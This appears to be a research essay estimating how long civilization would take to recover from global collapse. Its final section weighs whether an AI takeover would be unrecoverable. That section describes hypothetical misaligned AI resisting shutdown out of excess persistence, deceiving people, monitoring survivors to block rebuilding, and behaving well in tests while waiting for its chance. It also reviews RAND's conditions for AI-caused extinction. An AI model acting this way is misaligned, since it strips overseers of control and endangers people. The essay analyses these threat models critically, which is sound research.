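The rate comes from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's work on humanity's long survival. They gave it as a likely upper limit, because at that rate the genus *Homo* would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting two million years. They also gave a limit of 1 in 14,000 based on *Homo sapiens* alone.

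| Recovery time | Chance of surviving at 1 in 870,000 a year | Chance of surviving at 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 77% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 9% |

Rodriguez reports a range of 97% to 99.99% for the lower rate, so the 97% is slightly too high. The gap is larger at 1 in 14,000, where Rodriguez's lowest figure is 32% and the formula gives 9%. But that rate is implausibly high, given how long *Homo sapiens* has survived.

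A more serious weakness is the assumption that only natural extinction can interrupt recovery. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that war, engineered diseases or an adversary added a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year. The chance of lasting 3,700 years would fall from 99.6% to 69%, and the chance of lasting 33,000 years would be under 4%. The formula also leaves out the possibility that survivors avoid extinction but remain subsistence farmers indefinitely.

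Rodriguez published the estimate in a draft that was already outdated, and had become more pessimistic by then. In a November 2021 interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez's best guess had been a couple of thousand years at the longest.

In the interview, Rodriguez also gives an optimistic figure for population, saying that after a 90% loss, growth at the rate of early farming societies would restore the old population in about 240 years. That requires growth of almost 1% a year, but according to MacAskill's notes, the average between 10,000 BC and AD 1700 was 0.04%. At that rate, the same recovery would take more than 5,700 years. Hygiene and basic medicine should help the survivors' population grow much faster than that of early farmers, but a small population could still hold back recovery for longer than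 Rodriguez suggests.

### Jehn's estimate of 5,000 years

Florian Jehn, who reviews research on societal collapse, estimated the time from hunting and gathering to a modern economy at about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn added up three stages:

2,000 + 2,500 + 500 = 5,000 years

Jehn bases the estimate for the first stage, from foraging to established farming, mainly on a review of the ancient Near East, where this took about 2,000 years. Jehn also uses the lengths of prehistoric population downturns, but these are weak evidence because a population can shrink and regrow without inventing anything.

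Evidence on the second stage comes from a 2024 study by Wand and Hoyer, who used Seshat, a large database of past societies. They measured social complexity in 23 series, each following one region for as long as it developed without a major break. A conquest by outsiders, such as Rome's conquest of Egypt, ended a series. In most regions, complexity changed slowly at first, then grew rapidly, then levelled off. The growth typically took about 2,500 years. Egypt, China and the Inca lands developed largely independently, which suggests that complexity often follows farming. However, the study can't show how often this growth fails to start, because it could only time the growth in regions that developed complex societies.

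For the last stage, Jehn looked at the share of workers in farming, which began to fall in some European countries around 1500. China cut its share from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years, but it could copy countries that had already industrialized.

Jehn's range is narrower than Rodriguez's largely because Jehn assumes that conditions will be good and that each stage will happen. Jehn also makes no allowance for surviving books and tools, so 5,000 years could be too long. Jehn is less confident than Rodriguez that recovery would happen at all, and thinks survivors would probably reach a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years but is quite uncertain that they would get any further.

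That last step is uncertain because historians do not agree on why Britain industrialized. If a growing market was enough, Rome or Song China could have industrialized first. If it also took cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention, the combination may be rare. Rodriguez replies that a single industrial revolution is weak evidence of rarity, because trade spread British methods before anyone else had time to develop their own. But the Americas were isolated until 1492, and people there had farmed for thousands of years without coming close to industry. MacAskill acknowledges this but expects survivors to have an easier time, since they would probably still know something about industrial processes.

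### Coal, metals and fertilizer

Britain industrialized on coal that miners could reach with simple tools. *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that the easily accessible fossil fuels are gone, so a collapsed civilization could not return to industry by the same route.

MacAskill's figures suggest that this is wrong about coal. In 2010, surface-minable coal reserves held about 7,800 exajoules of energy, more than the 7,400 that people got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. One American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, holds about 24 exajoules, over half of what the world used between 1800 and 1850. But surface coal usually lies under a layer of rock, which miners now remove with enormous machines. Survivors with shovels could reach only some of it, and only if they lived nearby.

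MacAskill sees this as another reason to stop burning coal now. In a review of the book, Clover (2022) supports cutting emissions but says many readers would find it absurd, or too abstract, to do so for the sake of a future re-industrialization.

Survivors might be able to industrialize without coal. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who studies how people could rebuild, on whether a society could industrialize without fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". Dartnell's best option, using wood for heat and renewables for electricity, would work only for a fairly small population. Brazil already makes large amounts of charcoal, and Brazil and Argentina developed mainly on hydropower, oil and gas. But they could buy turbines from countries that had industrialized with coal, which survivors could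 not do.

Metals may be easier to get than they were the first time. Miners have taken much of the richest ore, but the metal is now in buildings and vehicles, and survivors could salvage it and melt it down. They could also salvage precision screws, which toolmakers took 200 to 300 years to perfect. Fertilizer would be a bigger problem. People have used up most of the bird droppings that once supplied phosphorus, so farmers would have to rely on crushed bones, manure and dead plants, as they did for most of history.

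Much of this help would not last. Cars can rust beyond recognition within decades, and reinforced concrete starts to degrade after about twenty years. Scrap would therefore be most useful to people who rebuilt quickly. By the end of Jehn's 5,000 years, little would be left to copy except the most durable objects.

### Climate, farming skills and weapons

Rodriguez became more pessimistic mainly because climate change could make farming harder to restart than assumed. MacAskill's best guess is that temperatures would stay roughly level for ten thousand years after emissions stopped, which is longer than the whole recovery would take in Jehn's account.

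MacAskill nonetheless finds it hard to see how even extreme warming could lead directly to collapse. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he expects farming to suffer in the tropics but much less in temperate regions, while frozen land farther north thaws. The book's notes add that, for part of the year, 15°C of warming would make parts of the tropics too hot for major crops to survive, but not Europe, China or North America. Crops that survive the heat can still yield poorly, though, and after a collapse, farmers without irrigation pumps or weather forecasts would find it harder to adapt than farmers today. Many of the world's small farmers also live in the tropics, so warming could do the most damage where farming skills are most common.

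Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, argues in Aeon that past collapses were often mild. The Maya collapse took three centuries and raised death rates by only 10% to 15%. But he expects a modern collapse to be worse, for four reasons.

People now depend much more on public infrastructure than they used to. A power failure in 1877 would have troubled hardly anyone, but during New York's blackout of July 1977, police arrested 4,500 looters and 550 officers were injured. Rodriguez replies that people rarely loot or fight over supplies after disasters. Studies of hurricanes and tsunamis support this, but victims of those disasters can usually expect outside help, and survivors of a worldwide collapse could not.

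Kemp's second reason is that most people in industrial countries can no longer live off the land and do not know how even simple goods such as zips work. Subsistence farmers are an important exception. Others would have to learn to farm before their stored food ran out. Rodriguez estimates that supermarket food and grain reserves would last survivors from a few days to a couple of weeks if half the population died, and could last careful survivors for years if 99% died. A smaller catastrophe could therefore leave people less time to learn, although it would also leave more farmers to teach them.

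Weapons are the third reason. When the Soviet Union fell, it had 39,000 nuclear weapons and 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Not all of this was brought under control. Warheads become unreliable without maintenance, but plutonium remains dangerous for tens of thousands of years. Rodriguez's extinction formula does not include this danger.

Kemp points out that modern economies are tightly linked, so a failure in one place can spread to others. This makes a worldwide collapse more likely, and such a collapse would leave survivors without the unharmed neighbours who helped in many past recoveries.

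### Seed vaults and stored manuals

Some people have tried to prepare for rebuilding. After the first atomic bombs, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked the university's chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about microfilming the records of civilization and burying about ten copies around the country. Metcalf drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped the plan partly because news of it might cause panic, and partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive a nuclear war.

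The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, holds more than a million seed samples. If survivors knew about the vault and could reach it, they could use the seeds to restore lost crop varieties.

Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014) is a guide to rebuilding from scratch. Its premise, according to a review by Stokes (2014), is that people in developed countries are disconnected from the skills that keep them alive. The book explains, for example, how to make soap from plant oil and ash, and how to heat wood in a sealed container to get tar, solvents and fuel. The Long Now Foundation, an American group that promotes long-term thinking, has started its own collection, the Manual for Civilization.

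A manual is unlikely to be enough for more complex goods. The loss of Roman concrete showed the limits of written instructions. The designer Thomas Thwaites built a toaster from raw materials, smelting ore and trying to make plastic, and the toaster worked for thirty seconds. Alexander Rose, the foundation's director, thinks that even working examples are not enough, because an aqueduct is useless without a society to maintain it.

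Stored knowledge would probably help most with simple techniques that people can test immediately. Someone who reads that boiling makes water safer can use the advice the same day. A chemist's handbook is less useful to readers without glassware, pure ingredients or a teacher.

### Repeated collapse

A civilization that recovers could collapse again. MacAskill gives an example of why one collapse should raise our estimate of the risk of another. Suppose there is a 90% chance that civilization at our level of technology is robust, with a 1% risk of collapse per century, and a 10% chance that it is fragile, with a 40% risk per century. The overall risk is about 5% per century. If civilization then collapses, it was probably fragile, so once it returns to the same level of technology, its risk of collapsing again is about 33% per century. Rodriguez also worries about repeated collapse, because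 each recovery would use up more of the easily reached resources.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated repeated collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures, with 200 runs of 1,000 years for each. In the model, a civilization uses part of its stock of resources every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or, in some futures, when a random disaster strikes. It then stays inactive for a set period, after which part of the stock returns and the civilization starts again.

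In one future, called Ouroboros, the civilization starts with a stock of 800 units and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. After 70 inactive years it gets back 35% of the original stock, or 280 units, which last another 215 years before it collapses again. It is inactive for about 140 of the 1,000 years, close to the average in the simulations.

Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run, and the share of time that civilization was active ranged from 38% to 100%. But Blanco and colleagues chose most of the numbers to fit the stories behind the futures. They state that the values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". The two futures that never collapsed use no resources and face no disasters. Living with the Land, the future in which civilization was active for the smallest share of time, is supposed to be a low-impact society, yet it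 uses resources faster than any other.

The model also assumes that recovery always happens, so its results provide no evidence about whether recovery would follow a real collapse. In the seven futures that always collapse, the inactive period averages between 40 and 100 years, far shorter than most of Rodriguez's and Jehn's estimates.

Blanco and colleagues conclude that using resources more slowly and restoring more of them after a collapse would usually help most. They suggest that seed vaults and stored manuals could increase how much is restored. The simulations cannot test this for manuals, because in them a civilization's level of technology does not affect its resources, and a society that loses nearly all its technical knowledge restarts as soon as one that loses none.

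## What the record implies for the claim that AI takeover is unrecoverable

The estimates of recovery time depend on survivors being free to rebuild. An AI in control of the world might stop them, so some writers conclude that people would never recover from a takeover. History supports part of their argument, but no past case tests its most important step, that the AI would remain willing and able to keep people from regaining power.

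### The argument and its premises

AISafety.info argues most directly that AI takeover would be unrecoverable in *Why would misaligned AI pose a threat that we can't deal with?*. It accepts that civilization is robust and that even the worst disasters have not irreversibly ruined it. But it argues that a powerful enough misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, would try to stop people from interfering so that the effects of its actions became permanent.

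Holden Karnofsky reasons similarly in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky thinks few things could bring civilization down for good, and worries most about something that can plan and invent as people do but could outnumber them and command more resources. Carlsmith supplies the contrast between damage that stays passive and agents that work to keep their power. Put together, these points make the following argument:

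1. After past catastrophes, survivors rebuilt.
2. They could rebuild because the hazard ended or did not respond to rebuilding.
3. An AI that took over would last, and would stop people from rebuilding.
4. Therefore, people would not recover from an AI takeover.

The conclusion follows from premise 3 alone. If an AI lasted and stopped every attempt to rebuild, recovery would fail regardless of what happened after the Black Death. Premises 1 and 2 answer the objection that people have always recovered before and so would recover again.

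### What history supports

Premise 1 holds for many regions but not all. Europe regained its population after the plague, but the Norse settlements in Greenland did not recover, and nobody restored the western Roman Empire. No case covers the whole world. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude only that past disasters show neither that recovery is guaranteed nor that permanent loss is inevitable.

Premise 2 needs amending. Europe's population recovered while plague was still returning, so a hazard can last for centuries without preventing recovery. Some past hazards also involved people who could respond to rebuilding. The Allies who occupied Germany in 1945 could have held back its recovery, but they allowed it once keeping Germany poor had become too expensive for them.

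An adversary can therefore permit recovery, or lose the power to prevent it. A better version of premise 2 is that survivors rebuilt when nobody remained both willing and able to stop them. The corresponding claim about AI is that it would remain both willing and able to prevent recovery. This is harder to establish than the claim that an AI would be an adversary, because recovery becomes possible if the AI loses either the motive or the capability.

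### Would the motive last?

The case for a lasting motive starts from the fact that an AI with almost any goal could achieve more of it with more energy, materials and computers, and less of it if people switched it off. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* begins its version of the argument with AIs that have long-term goals. The length of the goal matters because an AI that cared only about finishing a job by a deadline would have no reason to hold people down afterwards.

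Survivors might also threaten an AI by building a competing AI, as AISafety.info points out in *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*. The first AI could prevent this by monitoring everyone, everywhere. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues in a footnote that killing people sounds much easier than building a monitoring system that can catch every such project while clever people try to evade it. The Allies had to weigh the danger of a strong Germany against the drawbacks of a weak one, but an AI that needed nothing from people would only have to consider the danger of leaving them strong.

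Some resistance to correction could come from the same persistence that makes an AI useful. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that an agent has to persist through setbacks to finish a long project, but too much persistence leads it to treat a shutdown order as another setback to overcome. The paper also describes a possible remedy, which is for the system to be uncertain whether it has the right goal. It then has less reason to resist correction, because the people correcting it may be right.

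Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for a power-seeking AI shows at most that power would help agents with many different goals. It does not show that those agents would pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the law matter too. Slight misalignment would not be enough to make an AI seize power either. An AI that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned, but it would hardly overthrow them.

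Thorstad also tried a well-known thought experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by asking it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model listed sensible strategies, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and explained why this would be wrong. The answer shows that a model can understand a badly worded goal better than the thought experiment assumes. But it is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, since an AI with dangerous goals would have good reason to give the same answer. Carlsmith makes this point about tests in general.

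Even if Thorstad is right, the objection lowers p, the probability of a takeover, much more than it raises Q, the probability of avoiding a permanent loss once a takeover has happened. An AI that had just overthrown every government would have shown that it was willing to disempower people on an enormous scale. The objection still has some bearing on Q, because seizing power does not prove that the AI wants to keep it forever. The AI might complete its goal, or it might have seized power only to avoid being shut down and later decide that people are harmless.

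### Could an AI keep running without people?

The most detailed study of what an AI would need to cause human extinction is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the American research organization RAND published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively show AI to be an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining three weapons an AI might use.

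Launching all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would not be enough for an AI to kill everyone, because people are too dispersed for the explosions to hit them all and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Disease is more dangerous, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000. If their population grew by 1% a year without interruption, it would return to eight billion in about 920 years. A combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone it reached, but to kill everyone, the AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

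Of the threats RAND considered, heating the planet looked worst. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND counted this as a true extinction threat, though The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) notes that the researchers found it unclear how AI would help cause it.

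In RAND's analysis, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control of the necessary physical systems;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

An AI's need to operate without human maintainers matters most for recovery. If a pandemic killed enough people, RAND concluded, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Power stations need fuel and repairs, and computer chips wear out. Suppose a tenth of an AI's remaining chips failed every year (an invented figure) and it could not make more. It would lose half of them in less than seven years and 99.5% in fifty. Survivors could therefore outlast the AI even if they needed several centuries to rebuild.

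An AI that could run mines, power stations and chip factories with robots would not have this weakness. Cold Takes describes how a large population of AIs might get that far by recruiting or threatening human allies, acquiring property where nobody could switch them off, and then building robots and weapons. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could also run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If so, the AIs would have plenty of planners and engineers and would mainly be short of machines to do physical work.

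Until they overcame that shortage, the AIs would need people, so they would have reason to keep workers alive and towns functioning, as the kings who took over Roman provinces did. People would also have some leverage, since they could refuse to work or sabotage the machines. Carlsmith adds that AIs that outperformed the best individual workers might not outperform the best human organizations, especially if those organizations had trustworthy AI of their own.

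*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, an article by the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND asked the wrong question. Conquerors rarely kill everyone before they take control. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million people, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once an AI was in control, it could take its time deciding what to do with people, and one comment on the article says it would have billions of years.

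This is a fair criticism of treating extinction as the test of a takeover. But Germany lost control of the Netherlands because other armies drove it out within five years. A takeover of the whole world would leave no outside army to do that, so the Dutch example is better evidence that control takes little effort to win than that it is easy to lose.

### Three outcomes that the claim merges

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people who estimate the chance of "doom" from AI may mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Writers on recovery also often treat different outcomes as one. History has very different implications for a takeover that kills everyone, a takeover that leaves powerless survivors, and a collapse that also destroys the AI.

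AISafety.info expects a superintelligence with uncontested control to expand its industry exponentially. In *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* it suggests that factories, power plants and data centres could cover the Earth's surface and scorch it with waste heat. Survivors would die as a side effect, whether or not they tried to rebuild. This argument doesn't depend on the distinction between passive hazards and adversaries, because a hazard that kept growing would be enough to kill everyone. Past recoveries are also irrelevant to this outcome, because nobody would be left to recover.

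RAND's finding that extinction would have to be deliberate does not rule this out, because its three scenarios did not include an industry run by AI for its own purposes. But people might survive even such an expansion. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25% and the expected share of people who die at about half. Greenblatt attributes 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, but thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, so even slight concern for people might save them.

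Greenblatt guesses that there is an 85% chance of an AI having at least this slight motivation, and an 80% chance that it would be enough. Together, these give about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motivation exists and is enough. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little was no more than 10–15%. Neither person's estimate comes from data, and the gap between them shows how little anyone knows about the goals a future AI would have.

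The claim that AI takeover is unrecoverable best fits an outcome in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but an AI prevents them from regaining control. This outcome resembles Ord's permanent dystopia, which Bales (2025) describes as an imposed dictatorship.

For people never to regain control, the AI's rule would not have to last forever. It would only have to last longer than people did. Let c be the yearly chance that the AI's control ends, and d the yearly chance that the survivors die out while it lasts. If both are small and constant, the probability that control ends first is

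c / (c + d)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose d is 1 in 10,000. If c is 1 in 1,000, people have a 91% chance of outlasting the AI's control. If c is 1 in 100,000, they have only a 9% chance. The formula makes a prediction of permanence seem less far-fetched, because the regime does not have to last forever. But a regime that is hard to overthrow this century is not necessarily permanent. The assumption of constant rates may overstate people's chances, because an AI could use its time in power to remove whatever might bring it down.

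Colonial conquest and durable dictatorships show that a stronger group can dominate a weaker one for generations. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* develops the analogy between colonial conquest and AI takeover. But evidence from human rule is suggestive at best, because those rulers aged, quarrelled and needed their subjects' labour, and an AI might not.

Several AIs might also become rivals. Carlsmith points out that this need not help people, since chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world. West Germany and Paraguay benefited from rivalry between their conquerors because each conqueror could use them as an ally or a buffer. Rivalry between AIs would help people only if people had something to offer at least one of the AIs.

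An AI might kill billions of people, or wreck the systems that feed them, before it could maintain its own hardware. It would then stop working and leave a passive hazard behind, so the estimates of recovery after a worldwide collapse, though uncertain, would apply. Recovery could still fail. RAND warns that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster, and long-lived gases or pathogens could outlast the AI that released them. But the AI would not be there to resist rebuilding, so the argument above gives no reason to call this outcome permanent.

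### Separate evidence for permanence

Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) call for dividing a path to catastrophe into separate steps, including an initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the failure of recovery. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Showing that an AI could defeat every army would therefore not show that people could never regain control.

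They ask for a reason why recovery would stay out of reach. A lasting adversary is the right kind of reason, but proposing one is not evidence that it would last.

The chance of avoiding every permanent outcome also depends on how likely the outcomes are to occur together. Suppose a catastrophe leaves an 80% chance of avoiding each of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Multiplying these chances gives a 51% chance of avoiding all three, which is correct only if the outcomes are independent. The chance is 80% if the same AI would cause either all three or none, and 40% if no two could happen together.

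People could also lose control gradually, without a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organization could keep the legal right to switch off its AI systems but lose the staff and skills to work without them. If whole societies did this, there would be no destruction to recover from, so the historical baseline has little bearing on this case. Whether people could reverse it would depend on what they had kept in reserve, such as independent backup systems and workers who still knew how to run things by hand.

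### The best case on each side

The strongest argument that takeover is unrecoverable is that an AI could close off each route by which past domination ended. Foreign armies freed the Netherlands, but if an AI governed the whole world, there would be no foreign armies to intervene. The Allies found it expensive to support an impoverished Germany, whereas an AI with its own robots would not need to feed anyone. Human rulers die and their heirs quarrel, but an AI can copy itself and repair its hardware. Survivors could not rebuild in secret for long, because an advanced economy needs mines, power stations and factories that are hard to hide. The AI would also have more reason to stop them as they came closer to building a rival AI.

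The best reply is that this describes an AI that already has every advantage. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a system that is better than people at many tasks can do anything. The first AI to attempt a takeover might need human technicians, face rival AIs and control only part of the world. Lawfare similarly criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, for leaving questions open, including whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. AISafety.info itself lists ways people could survive, including by stopping an AI partway through its attempt or making a deal with it.

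The reply is a strong argument against the claim that any AI takeover would be permanent. It is a much weaker argument against the narrower claim that a takeover would be permanent if the AI were self-sufficient and had lasting, hostile goals. The narrower claim is plausible, but partly because its description of the AI already assumes lasting control.

Evidence about AI could do more to settle the disagreement than further study of plagues and wars, which would do little. The claim that takeover is unrecoverable would be stronger if robots began running power stations, mines and chip factories for long periods without human repairs, if AI systems kept their goals when developers tried to change them, or if many copies of a system cooperated reliably against human instructions. The reply would be stronger if automated industry kept breaking down without people, or if capable systems accepted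 correction even when that meant failing at a task they had worked on for months.

Good behaviour in tests would be harder to interpret. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect. Fewer such attempts could therefore mean that developers had fixed the problem, or that the systems had learned to wait.
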